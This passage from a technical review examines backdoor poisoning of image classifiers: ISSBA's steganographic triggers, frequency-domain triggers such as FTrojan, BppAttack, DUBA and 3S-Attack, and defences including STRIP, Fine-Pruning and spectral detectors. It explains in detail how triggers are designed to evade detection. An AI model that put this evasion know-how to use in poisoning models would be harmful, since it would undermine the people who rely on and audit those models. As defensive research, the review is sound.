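These numbers probably overstate how much of the backdoor survives. The alternative triggers are computed separately for each image, and work on adversarial examples showed that such changes easily fool clean networks too. On CIFAR-10 models with the same three backdoors, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded 97–99% of the time with changes of at most 8 levels. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models but don't report doing so for the alternative ones, so it is unclear how many of the successes depend on the backdoor.

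A single alternative trigger that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, but Abad's team leaves that for future work. Wang's experiment with switched-off neurons is closer to such evidence because both of its triggers were fixed patterns, but the result comes from one model with a visible trigger.

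## A different hidden message in every image: sample-specific triggers (2020–2021)

Trigger inversion looks for one change that works on many images. In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues argued that most backdoor defences depend on the trigger being the same in every image. They built an attack, ISSBA, that hides the same short text in every poisoned image but uses a neural network to encode it as a different pattern of noise each time. Benchmarks usually list the attack as SSBA.

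The attacker is a data supplier who alters some training images, changes their labels and knows nothing about the model. The Input-Aware attack of the same year also varies its trigger, but its attacker must control training.

### An encoder, a decoder and four penalties

ISSBA's design comes from *StegaStamp* (2019), a system for hiding web links in photographs so that a camera can read them from a print or a screen. It consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image and a text and returns a slightly altered image. The decoder takes only the altered image and tries to recover the text. The attacker trains both together on clean images to minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

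- **Squared pixel change.** This term grows with the squared difference between the original and the altered image, so it keeps the overall change small.
- **LPIPS.** This term is the LPIPS score between the two images, so it favours changes that should be hard for people to see.
- **Critic.** A third network learns to distinguish altered images from originals. The encoder's penalty is high when the critic succeeds, which discourages any telltale texture.
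- **Message error.** For each bit of the text, this term is −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct value. Without it, the encoder could minimise the other three terms by changing nothing.

No loss term limits the largest change to a single pixel value or requires the noise to differ between images. The noise differs because the encoder adapts it to each image, and the least noticeable way to write a bit is probably different in grass than in sky.

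Once the encoder and decoder are trained, the attacker needs only the encoder. It writes a text that stands for the target class, such as its name or number, into some of the classifier's training images, and the attacker gives these images the target label. The classifier never receives the text itself, but the decoder can recover it from any altered image. The poisoned images therefore share something a network can detect, even though the pixel changes differ from image to image.

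Li, Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two different images get different triggers. If "trigger" means the change to the pixel values, the 2019 attack that hid text in the lowest bits already met this definition. The definition still allows a trigger made for one image to work on another.

### What the attack achieved

The team tested ISSBA on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 training images each, and on photographs of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. All images were 224×224 pixels, and the classifier was a ResNet-18. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet and 100% on faces. Compared with clean models, accuracy on unmodified images fell by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.8 on faces. With 2% poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both datasets.

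These rates are shares of the whole training set, and the poisoned share of the target class is much higher. On ImageNet, 10% is 10,000 images, twenty times as many as the target class originally had, so about 95% of the images with the target label are poisoned. Even at 2%, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones in that class by four to one. A person who looked through the class would see mostly pictures of other things, even if the encoder had hidden the text perfectly.

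Training the encoder and decoder took seven and a half hours on ImageNet and less than four on faces. The encoder then needed 0.2 seconds per image. An attacker can reuse a trained encoder on a different dataset. An encoder trained on faces gave 99.4% attack success on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on faces.

The backdoor also worked on images unlike any in the training set. When the ISSBA encoder was run on 1,000 photographs from another collection and 1,000 images of random noise, at least 99.9% of each set activated the backdoor. The classifier had therefore learned to respond to what the encoder adds, whatever the image shows.

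### The size of the noise

Li, Li and colleagues compared their trigger with two versions of the corner square. One has 10% opacity, which they call the Blended Attack, and the other is solid white and represents BadNets. The table gives their ImageNet results. The root mean square change is the square root of MSE, and both it and the ℓ2 length can be calculated from the PSNR.

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | Maximum change (levels) | Root mean square change (levels) | ℓ2 (levels) | Attack success |
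|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 25.6 | 236 | 13.3 | 5,170 | 99.7% |
| Square at 10% opacity | 45.8 | 23 | 1.3 | 510 | 95.8% |
| ISSBA | 27.2 | 83 | 11.1 | 4,320 | 99.5% |

ISSBA's noise is not tiny by any of these measures. Its PSNR is only 1.6 dB better than the solid white square's. A typical pixel value changes by about 11 levels, and the largest change is 83. A SIG sine with a strength of about 16 levels would have the same PSNR, and Barni's team could still see their sine at 20. The figures are similar on faces, with a PSNR of 28.7 dB and a maximum change of 91 levels.

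The faint square scores better than ISSBA on both measures that the team chose for stealthiness, although the square is easier to see on a dark background. The team considers its own images natural-looking, which may well be right, since two of the four penalties push the noise towards places where it is hard to notice. But the team based this judgement on example pictures and did not test it on observers.

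The size probably comes from the encoder's original purpose, which was to hide links in printed photographs. These links have to survive the printer and the camera, so *StegaStamp* trains its networks with simulated blur, noise and JPEG compression between the encoder and the decoder. A message needs a strong signal to survive all this. *StegaStamp* has a PSNR of 28.5 dB for 100-bit messages, and its changes are sometimes visible in flat areas of an image. The text in the lowest bits had a PSNR of 47.7 dB, but a small rotation destroyed a similar trigger.

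### Does a trigger made for one image work on another?

To test how specific the triggers are, the team added the noise that the encoder had made for one test image to a different one. If the model needed noise fitted to each image, this should almost never activate the backdoor.

| Noise made for | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| the same image | 99.5% | 100% |
| another image | 23.3% | 98.1% |

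On ImageNet, borrowed triggers still worked 23.3% of the time, so the noise patterns share something that the model responds to. On faces, a borrowed trigger worked almost as well as the image's own. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that this is because facial features are similar. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs, which puts eyes and mouths in roughly the same places, so the encoder may produce similar noise for every face.

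How specific the triggers are therefore depends on the data. The face triggers meet the paper's definition because their pixels differ, but their effects on the model are nearly interchangeable. This makes the face data a useful check on the paper's thesis that defences fail against ISSBA because it has no shared trigger. If that is right, defences should do much better on faces than on ImageNet.

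One result suggests this. When the classifier was a VGG-16, Neural Cleanse gave ISSBA a higher anomaly index than either square trigger on faces, but the lowest of the three on ImageNet. The team still counts the face result as a failure for the defence because the recovered pattern was meaningless. However, even a poor reconstruction of the trigger can reveal the target class.

### The shared-trigger thesis

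Li, Li and colleagues hold that earlier attacks were easy to stop mostly because each used the same trigger in every image, whatever the trigger looked like. This differs from the explanation Li, Xue and colleagues gave for their faint triggers. If Li, Li and colleagues are right, a large trigger that varies between images can be harder to stop than a tiny one that stays the same.

The experiments cannot fully test this because ISSBA differs from the two squares in two ways. Its noise varies from image to image, and it covers the whole image, while both squares occupy less than 1% of it. A defence that stops the squares but misses ISSBA may depend on the trigger being the same in every image, on its being compact, or on both. To tell which, the experiments would also have needed to test a fixed noise pattern that covers the whole image and has the same PSNR as ISSBA.

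The square at 10% opacity has about an eighth of ISSBA's ℓ2 length. If smaller triggers were harder to stop, this square should have been the hardest in the comparison.

### Mixing the image with others: STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image when it reaches the model. It blends the image with, say, 100 clean images and examines the model's predictions for the mixtures. A picture of a ship blended with pictures of dogs and cars should get many different labels. If the ship picture carries a trigger that survives the blending, every mixture gets the target label.

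They measure the variety of the predictions by their entropy. For one mixture, with probability yᵢ for class i:

H = −Σ yᵢ·log₂ yᵢ

H is 0 if the model is certain of one class and 3.3 if it spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes. STRIP averages H over all the mixtures and rejects the image if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them are rejected.

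At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs, and 1.85% of those with a small square on MNIST. It was also fast on traffic signs, where ten mixtures were enough and added 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the model takes for one prediction.

The method assumes that the trigger works on any image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss a trigger that works only on certain source classes, because a mixture may no longer look like one of those classes. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness.

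Li, Li and colleagues found higher entropy for ISSBA than for either square, so STRIP has more trouble detecting it. They compared entropy scores but did not report how many triggered images STRIP would miss at a given false alarm rate. With the VGG-16, the entropy was significantly higher on both data sets. Specificity does not easily explain the face result, because noise made for one face works on nearly every other face. The blending may have weakened the noise too much.

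### Does mixing destroy a faint trigger?

Li, Xue and colleagues had similarly claimed that STRIP is ineffective against their own triggers, the hidden text and the optimised noise, because the triggers are small perturbations that blending breaks. They ran no experiment with STRIP to support this.

Blending two images weakens a trigger, but it also reduces the variation between clean images. If the two images get equal weight, a fixed pattern has half its original strength. Clean images vary along the pattern's direction with standard deviation σ, and the average of two unrelated images varies by σ/√2. The trigger's strength relative to this variation therefore falls by a factor of only √2. A chessboard pattern that stood out by 5.5 standard deviations before blending would still stand out by 3.9 afterwards.

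Whether the model still responds depends on how far the trigger can fall below its training strength before the backdoor fails. Xiang's team found that models trained on a chessboard pattern responded to chessboards with less than a tenth of the length of the training pattern. A backdoor that tolerant should still work when its trigger loses half its strength.

Gao and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that making a trigger faint or spreading it across the image was not enough to defeat STRIP. They made one trigger 90% transparent, which they describe as almost imperceptible. The backdoor worked 99.93% of the time, and STRIP missed only 0.10% of the triggered images while rejecting 0.5% of clean ones. They also spread a Hello Kitty picture over the whole image at 70% transparency, and STRIP separated triggered from clean images perfectly.

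The claim is more plausible for the hidden text than for the noise. Networks had trouble learning the shorter texts, so such a backdoor may be only just strong enough to work. But in most of the text experiments the trigger worked only on images from a single source class, and STRIP is weak against such backdoors even when the trigger is clearly visible.

An attacker can also target STRIP. Gao's team trained a backdoored model to give random labels to blended images that carry the trigger, which removed the difference in entropy. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3, compared with an average of about 1.1 in the ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger, so a defender who looked at clean images alone could see that something was wrong.

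### Cutting out the suspicious region: SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) also checks incoming images, but it looks for the trigger's location. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map from the model's gradients showing the regions that most influenced the prediction. SentiNet keeps the regions above 15% of the map's peak, except those that also support other plausible classes. It then pastes what remains onto clean test images and counts how many the model now assigns to the suspect image's class.

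A large region could change predictions just by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with the same region filled with noise. A trigger changes many predictions when it is intact but few when noise replaces it. Across three kinds of attack, SentiNet caught 96.2% of malicious images on average and passed 95.4% of harmless ones.

Chou and colleagues explicitly assume that the malicious region is small and contiguous, and that it works on many images. ISSBA always violates the first assumption, but violates the second mainly on ImageNet. A sine wave or a blended cartoon would also violate the first, even though neither varies between images.

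The ISSBA team compared the heat maps but did not run the full method. The maps highlighted both squares but no trigger region in ISSBA's images. We would expect the same result for any trigger without a location, so it is weak evidence for the shared-trigger thesis.

Another test in the same paper gives the thesis some support. The team adapted an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single optimised pattern that works on many images, and the heat maps consistently identified it. The paper does not state how much of the image the pattern covered, but if it covered the whole image, Grad-CAM can reveal a shared trigger even when it isn't compact.

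### Removing idle neurons: Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Gu's team had noticed that triggers activate neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender therefore runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by their average activity, and removes them one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen too far.

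When pruning was allowed to lower accuracy by up to 4%, it cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, of a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and of a traffic-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%. These rates dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons.

Pruning relies on the backdoor and the ordinary task using different neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can make both use the same neurons, so they added a second step in which the defender fine-tunes the pruned model on clean images. They called the combination Fine-Pruning.

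Li, Li and colleagues expected a varying trigger to resist pruning because a simple fixed pattern needs only a few separate neurons, while a more complicated one may share neurons with the ordinary task. Their results were consistent with this. After 20% of the neurons were removed from a ResNet-18, the square at 10% opacity succeeded less than 10% of the time, while ISSBA succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, ISSBA's success rate stayed above 95% even with 60% of the neurons removed.

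This is the study's clearest evidence against the idea that small triggers are hard to defend against. The faintest of the three triggers was the easiest to remove, while pruning barely weakened ISSBA, whose trigger has more than eight times the ℓ2 length. However, the test does not show that ISSBA survives Fine-Pruning, because the team describes only the pruning and not the retraining that should follow it. Liu's team had already found that pruning alone was not enough to stop a determined attacker.

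### Outliers in the training data: Spectral Signatures

A buyer of data can look for poisoned images before using the final model. The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, it then collects the network's internal features for every image with that label and finds the direction in which they vary most. An image's outlier score measures how far its features lie from the class average along this direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

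According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a later work on removing backdoors, the idea behind the method is that a trigger gives all poisoned images a consistent feature, so they end up closer to one another than to the clean images of their class. This consistency is in features inside the network, whereas the shared-trigger assumption is about pixels. ISSBA's noise differs from image to image, but the classifier still has to turn all of it into evidence for the same class, so the features could be consistent even though the pixels are not.

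Li, Li and colleagues computed scores for 50 clean and 50 triggered images and found that the clean ones had unexpectedly large scores. They conclude that ISSBA resists the method, but the number of poisoned images is a simpler explanation.

Suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned and clean images are a distance D apart. The average of the whole class lies between them, about (1 − ε)·D from the poisoned images and about ε·D from the clean ones. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned images are 19 times as far from the class average as the clean ones, so they stand out. In the ISSBA experiment on ImageNet, 95% of the class was poisoned, which makes the clean images the outliers.

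*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* requires ε to be below one half for this reason. It matters little whether the ISSBA team averaged over the training images with the target label or over the 100 images it scored, because most of the images are poisoned in the first case and exactly half are in the second. A plain white square at the same poisoning rate could produce the same result, so the test gives little evidence about whether varying the trigger helps. At 95%, a defender would hardly need the method, since the target class would be more than twenty times its expected size.

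Of the four defences, pruning therefore supports the thesis best, though even that result could be due to the trigger's spread. The STRIP result on faces and the SentiNet heat maps have other likely explanations.

### Models taken from Android apps

Most backdoor experiments use networks that the researchers trained themselves. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tried learned steganography on models already in use. They examined 38,387 Android apps and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. Forty of the models classify images, and the team identified the purpose and class names of 11 of these. The 11 models recognise traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia, among other things.

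The team planted backdoors in copies of these 11 models, using a trigger of the *StegaStamp* type. For comparison, they also used a white square, a faint noise pattern that is the same in every image, and DeepPayload, an earlier attack that attaches a separate trigger detector to the model. The averages over the 11 models were:

| Attack | Attack success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.2% |
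| White square | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Fixed noise | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| DeepPayload | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Learned steganography | 96.4% | 91.2% |

Models from real apps were thus about as easy to backdoor as laboratory models. The type of trigger made little difference. Learned steganography had a clear advantage over DeepPayload, but it beat the white square by only one percentage point on average and had the highest success rate of the four attacks on only five of the 11 models.

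Wei and colleagues describe their triggers as imperceptible, with a PSNR of 26.4 dB on ImageNet and 27.4 dB on traffic signs. These values are again close to ISSBA's, and the changes are far from tiny. They stress that their PSNR is at least 5.5 dB better than that of the other attacks, but the other attacks in their comparison made unusually large changes. The white square they tested had a PSNR of 15.0 dB on ImageNet, compared with 25.6 dB for the one in the ISSBA study, so its mean squared change was more than eleven times as large.

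The study also repeats the argument that shared triggers are easy to detect and sample-specific ones are not, but it tests no backdoor detector on any of the models. It recommends protections meant to keep attackers from getting a usable copy of a model, such as encrypting the model and the file with its class names. That file matters because an attacker who does not know what a model's outputs mean cannot choose a target class.

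## Looking for triggers in the frequency spectrum (2021 onwards)

ISSBA's noise differs from image to image, so two poisoned images may have few pixel changes in common. They can still share a broader property, such as more fine detail than photographs normally have, which is visible in their frequency spectra. Since 2021, some researchers have searched spectra for triggers, and others have designed triggers that barely change the spectrum.

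### From pixels to frequencies

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour channel g of N×N pixels, the strength of each pattern is

D(u, v) = w(u)·w(v)·Σ g(x, y)·cos[π(x + ½)u/N]·cos[π(y + ½)v/N]

The sum runs over all pixels (x, y). The indices u and v go from 0 to N − 1 and count half-waves across and down the image. D(0, 0) is therefore proportional to the average brightness, and the highest indices belong to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. The factor w is √(1/N) for index 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. With this scaling, the squares of the D values add up to the same total as the squares of the pixel values. A trigger therefore has the same ℓ2 length and PSNR whether it is measured in pixel values or D values, and the transform changes only how that length is distributed among the values.

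Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, so most of the image's energy (the sum of squared amplitudes) lies at low frequencies. On average, energy falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f², so there is about a hundredth as much at ten times the frequency.

A change that is faint in the pixels can stand out in the spectrum, at frequencies where photographs have little energy. In the earlier comparison, uniform brightening by 5 levels adds 160 to D(0, 0) in a 32×32 channel, and clean images vary most in that coefficient. A chessboard of ±5 levels has its largest coefficient, about 130, at D(31, 31), which represents the finest pattern. If clean photographs typically have a value of 20 there, the chessboard is obvious.

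### A detector that never saw the triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built a detector on this principle. They made crudely altered copies of clean images by adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint second image. They then trained a small neural network to tell the copies from the clean images by their spectra. The training data included none of the triggers used in the test, and the method needs no access to the suspect classifier.

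On average, the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a set of faces. The team also trained the same kind of detector on raw pixels. Here are the percentages caught for five of the seven triggers on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Spectrum | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White corner square | 90.5 | 1.4 |
| Blended cartoon | 96.3 | 30.9 |
| Watermark | 99.99 | 72.2 |
| Noise with a small ℓ2 norm | 99.99 | 56.5 |
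| Noise with a small ℓ0 norm | 100 | 0.0 |

The two noise triggers, which Li, Xue and colleagues designed in 2019 to be invisible, were among the easiest to catch, while the plainly visible square was the hardest. A simpler, linear detector caught 100% of the ℓ2 noise and 28% of the squares, an even larger gap.

The test was not fully independent, because the detector had trained on patterns similar to every trigger it later detected. The random blocks resemble the square, the faint second images resemble the blended cartoon, and the random noise resembles the noise triggers.

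Zeng and colleagues attribute the traces to several causes. A small patch has sharp edges, which only high-frequency patterns can reproduce. Optimised noise is already high-frequency, and networks that generate images leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size. For blended triggers, they cite the mixing of two unrelated images. This explanation seems incomplete because the DCT is linear, so mixing two ordinary photographs only mixes two ordinary spectra. The sharp outlines of the Hello Kitty cartoon are a more likely cause.

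The reported accuracies imply false alarm rates of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10, 1.4% on faces and 12% on traffic signs, since half of each test set was clean. Even a 2.3% rate is a burden if triggers are rare. If ten of 10,000 incoming images contained triggers, the detector would flag about 230 clean ones.

The false-alarm rate rises steeply when the clean images come from a new source, evidently because fine grain or noise from a camera can look much like a trigger. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 still caught at least 96% of triggered German traffic signs, but it also flagged 63% of the clean ones. After brief retraining on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies, false alarms fell to 17%, but detection of the blended cartoon trigger fell from 96% to 46%. On Chinese traffic signs, detectors trained on CIFAR-10 or German signs flagged 71–76% of clean images before such retraining and 25–33% after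 it.

### The spectrum of a sine wave

SIG was not among the triggers in that test. The Fourier transform, which uses both sines and cosines, represents a SIG wave with f = 6 by a single pair of coefficients, at +6 and −6 cycles across the image. The DCT uses only cosines that start at their peak at the image's edge, so a sine wave doesn't line up with them and its energy spreads to neighbouring coefficients.

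On an image 32 pixels wide, six full waves correspond to u = 12. About 31% of the trigger's energy is at that frequency, another 31% at u = 11 and 25% at u = 13, all with v = 0 because the stripes don't vary from top to bottom. So three of the channel's 1,024 coefficients hold 87% of the energy. At Δ = 20, each of the three changes by about 230 to 250.

A defender who suspected stripes could directly check the frequency spectrum for SIG's spike. Zeng's detector instead learned the broad high-frequency traces that blocks, noise and blends leave, and SIG's spike is well below the highest frequencies.

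Later tests suggest that frequency detection works poorly against SIG. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023), the frequency detector had an AUROC of 0.63 for SIG on CIFAR-10 training images and 0.56 on test images, where guessing gives 0.5. In *BaDExpert* (2023), which compares defences for a finished model, filtering inputs with a frequency detector cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero for the corner patch, but only from 82.7% to 43.5% for SIG. The filter also lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points.

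*BaDExpert* also reports an AUROC of 68% for SIG. This is weaker evidence against the detector than it seems, because the AUROC was only about 75% even for triggers that the detector stopped completely. The scores were probably low because they were computed on images with added noise.

The paper attributes the poor result to SIG's stealthier trigger. This is doubtful, because SIG's trigger has a PSNR of only about 25 dB, and the same filter completely stopped BppAttack (described below), whose trigger is much fainter.

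### Smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector with a trigger that has no high frequencies. Blurring existing triggers worked badly. Attacks using blurred patches and photographs succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 85.5% to 76.3%.

According to the statistical theory of poisoning, a smooth trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in light and shading because clean images vary a lot at low frequencies.

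The team therefore optimised the trigger on a trained classifier. Their program repeatedly computed which change would push images towards another class, blurred that change and added it to the trigger. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point. A similar trigger for traffic signs succeeded 97.9% of the time, and the original detector caught 55% of the signs that carried it.

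Retraining the detector on smooth triggers restored much of its performance, and it caught 86% of the triggered signs, which reduced the attack's success rate to 13%. On CIFAR-10, after training on one blurred pattern, the detector recognised that pattern but missed the others. After training on the optimised trigger, it caught 89% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen.

The paper shows these triggers magnified five times but gives no PSNR for them, so it is unclear how much larger a smooth trigger has to be. Later experiments with frequency triggers help answer that.

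### FTrojan and the price of low frequencies

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, add a trigger directly to the spectrum. Their attack, FTrojan, separates an image's brightness from its colour, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It then adds a fixed amount to two coefficients in each colour channel, one at a middle frequency and one at the highest, and transforms the image back. This leaves a faint, fine pattern over the whole picture that is essentially the same in every image.

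With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and the labels changed, FTrojan succeeded 99.97% of the time at a PSNR of 40.9 dB. SIG's PSNR was 25.2 dB in the same comparison, so its mean squared change to the pixels was about 37 times as large.

An earlier version of the paper, *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), also moved the trigger to other frequencies while keeping its strength, and therefore its ℓ2 length, the same. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 14% to 84% at the three lowest positions and from 90% to 99.9% at the six higher ones. Results on traffic signs were similar. So at a fixed size, the frequencies that make a trigger easy to learn are mostly those where it stands out in the spectrum.

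Yue, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*, measured what an attacker pays for moving down. Their attack leaves the labels correct and sets a few coefficients to chosen values. They adjusted the strength so that each version succeeded at least 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, then tested the model on blurred images:

| Frequencies altered | PSNR (dB) | Success rate | Success rate after blurring |
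|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31.2 | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| Lower | 24.1 | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Lowest | 21.6 | 88.2% | 84.7% |

The versions that still work after blurring are no longer faint. The middle one, which the team chose for its main experiments, changes images slightly more than SIG does. But using blurring as a defence also cut the model's accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 57.3%.

The FTrojan paper had tested filtering the training images instead. A simple blur lowered the attack's success rate to 26% on CIFAR-10 but also lowered the model's accuracy by 17 points. BM3D, a more sophisticated noise-removal method, cut the success rate to 16% while lowering accuracy by less than five points. The paper treats every such loss as too large, but some users would probably accept losing five points to make a backdoor fail most of the time.

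The team tested FTrojan with three general outlier detectors rather than Zeng's detector. It ran them on the spectra of a training set in which 5% of the images were poisoned. Only 5–6% of the images ranked most anomalous carried the trigger, about what random selection would give. These methods compare images across all frequencies at once, so they can easily miss a few altered coefficients among thousands.

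Averaging coefficients across a class should work much better, because FTrojan always adds the same amount at the same place. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about a third of the images labelled as the target class carry the trigger. Adding 30 to one coefficient in those images shifts the class average by about 10. Even if that coefficient has a standard deviation of 20 in clean images, the shift is more than thirty times the standard error of an average over about 7,000 images. A buyer of data could make this comparison for every class and frequency, but it isn't possible when checking single images during use.

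*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for an inconspicuous trigger while limiting the ℓ2 distance between the clean and poisoned spectra. With the scaling used above, that distance equals the ℓ2 distance between the images, so the limit keeps the trigger small. Only the choice of frequencies, however, can keep the trigger out of the parts of the spectrum where photographs have little energy.

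### Fewer colours: BppAttack

BppAttack hides no message and adds no pattern. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, use a slight loss of colour depth as the trigger, since people rarely notice one. The attack rounds every eight-bit colour value to the nearest of 32 permitted values, the number that five bits allow:

T(x) = round(x·31/255)·255/31

The permitted values are about 8.2 levels apart, so rounding changes a value by at most about 4 levels. For example, 138 becomes 140. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, the PSNR is about 41 dB.

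Rounding alone can turn a smooth sky into visible bands, so the attack uses dithering, an old printing and display technique that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. If one pixel comes out too bright, the next ones tend to come out darker, which keeps the average colour of the area right. Dithering lowers the PSNR by about one decibel.

This small a change in colour depth is hard for a model to learn, so the attacker has to control training. Training includes images with other small changes, which the model must learn to ignore, so that only the reduced colour depth activates the backdoor. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. It worked at colour depths of up to six bits and weakened at seven, where rounding changes a value by at most one level. Triggers in the lowest bit plane, which change values by about as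 much, were also close to the limit of what classifiers could learn from small photographs.

Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the *WaNet* visibility study with 40 people. The participants wrongly sorted 49.4% of the traffic signs for BppAttack, which is what guessing would produce, but only 2.2% for SIG.

The frequency detector in *BaDExpert* had the opposite difficulty on CIFAR-10. It stopped BppAttack, whose success rate fell from 99.8% to zero, but let about half of SIG's successful attacks through. Dithering, which hides BppAttack's trigger from people, probably also makes it easier to detect in the spectrum. Neighbouring errors cancel, so little of the change remains at low frequencies and most of it lies at high frequencies, where photographs have the least energy.

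The attack's inventors suggest measuring colour depth, an even simpler check. A five-bit image has at most 32 different values in each channel, while a typical photograph has many more. A program can count these values quickly, but the check only works if nobody has resized or compressed the image since the attacker altered it.

### Hiding in pixels and frequencies at once

Later attacks try to evade both human and spectral inspection. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DUBA, which takes its trigger from the fine detail in a fixed picture of a dog's ear. A wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse version and layers of detail, and DUBA mixes the ear's detail into two of those layers. It then restores the strength of every frequency to that of the clean image, so that only the positions of the waves differ. Finally, it blends the result with the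 clean image in the DCT domain, then removes the trigger from randomly chosen pixels.

The blending step is equivalent to an ordinary blend of pixels. The paper says this would be true with one DCT and applies two to avoid it, but two linear transforms in a row are still linear. The result is λ²·(altered image) + (1 − λ²)·(clean image), so the step can help hide the trigger only by making it smaller. At the paper's λ of 0.7, it cuts the trigger's pixel values by about half, which improves the PSNR by about 6 dB.

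DUBA's PSNR was 36–38 dB on four data sets, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. A frequency detector caught 49.96% of its images, compared with 96.4% of those that used a blended picture as the trigger. Gao, Chen and colleagues count this as evasion, but whether it is depends on the detector's false alarm rate, which they don't give. If the detector also flags half of all clean images, it can't distinguish DUBA's images from clean ones. If it flags only 2% of clean images, its alarms are informative, and an attacker who uses the trigger five times has about a 97% chance of setting off at least one, assuming detections are independent.

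*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) takes its trigger from the target class. The attacker trains a clean model and uses Grad-CAM heat maps to find the parts of a target-class image that matter most for its classification. The attacker then finds the frequencies whose strength stays nearly the same when the rest of the image is removed. The attack shifts those frequencies in other images towards their values in the target-class image, and caps the change to any pixel.

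The trigger occupies 1–5% of the spectrum and has no regular layout. A frequency detector flagged 1.5% of triggered traffic signs and 1.0% of triggered animal photographs. The traffic sign rate matches the detector's apparent false alarm rate, so the detector could not distinguish triggered signs from clean ones.

This evasion did not require an especially small change to the images. The PSNR was 32.8 dB on traffic signs, well below FTrojan's, and 30.8 dB on animals. Other methods could still detect the attack. Neural Cleanse identified the target class on traffic signs but missed it on animals. Activation Clustering, which checks whether a class's images split into two groups inside the network, identified the target class on both.

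### How well frequency detection has held up

Several papers have rebuilt Zeng's detector and run it on triggers the original study did not test. One of them, *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), also includes a low-frequency trigger. The table shows the results, with AUROC ranging from 0 to 1. The column for *BaDExpert* gives the attack's success rate without and with the detector. The last two columns give the percentage of triggered images caught.

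| Trigger | *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, AUROC | *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, AUROC | *BaDExpert*, success | Yin and colleagues, traffic signs | Gao, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 0.92 | 0.99 | 100 → 0 | 100 | 92 |
| Blended picture | 0.79 | 0.97 | 92 → 11 | – | 96 |
| SIG | 0.56 | – | 83 → 44 | – | – |
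| Smooth or low-frequency | 0.48 | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| ISSBA | – | 0.90 | 99.9 → 0 | 100 | – |
| BppAttack | – | – | 99.8 → 0 | 99 | – |
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.57 | 94 → 87 | 6 | 69 |

ISSBA is poor at evading frequency detectors, even though its noise varies from image to image. A frequency detector can pick up a kind of disturbance that the images share even when their pixel patterns differ, and ISSBA's encoder may leave the same high-frequency traces as other image-generating networks.

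Some of the high detection rates come from unusually strong triggers. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, ISSBA had a PSNR of 19.0 dB on traffic signs, against 27–29 dB in its original study on larger images. BppAttack had 24.6 dB in the same tests, far below the 40 dB or so that five bits per colour channel should give. The result in *BaDExpert*, which largely followed the original settings, is better evidence that the detector catches the faint version of the trigger.

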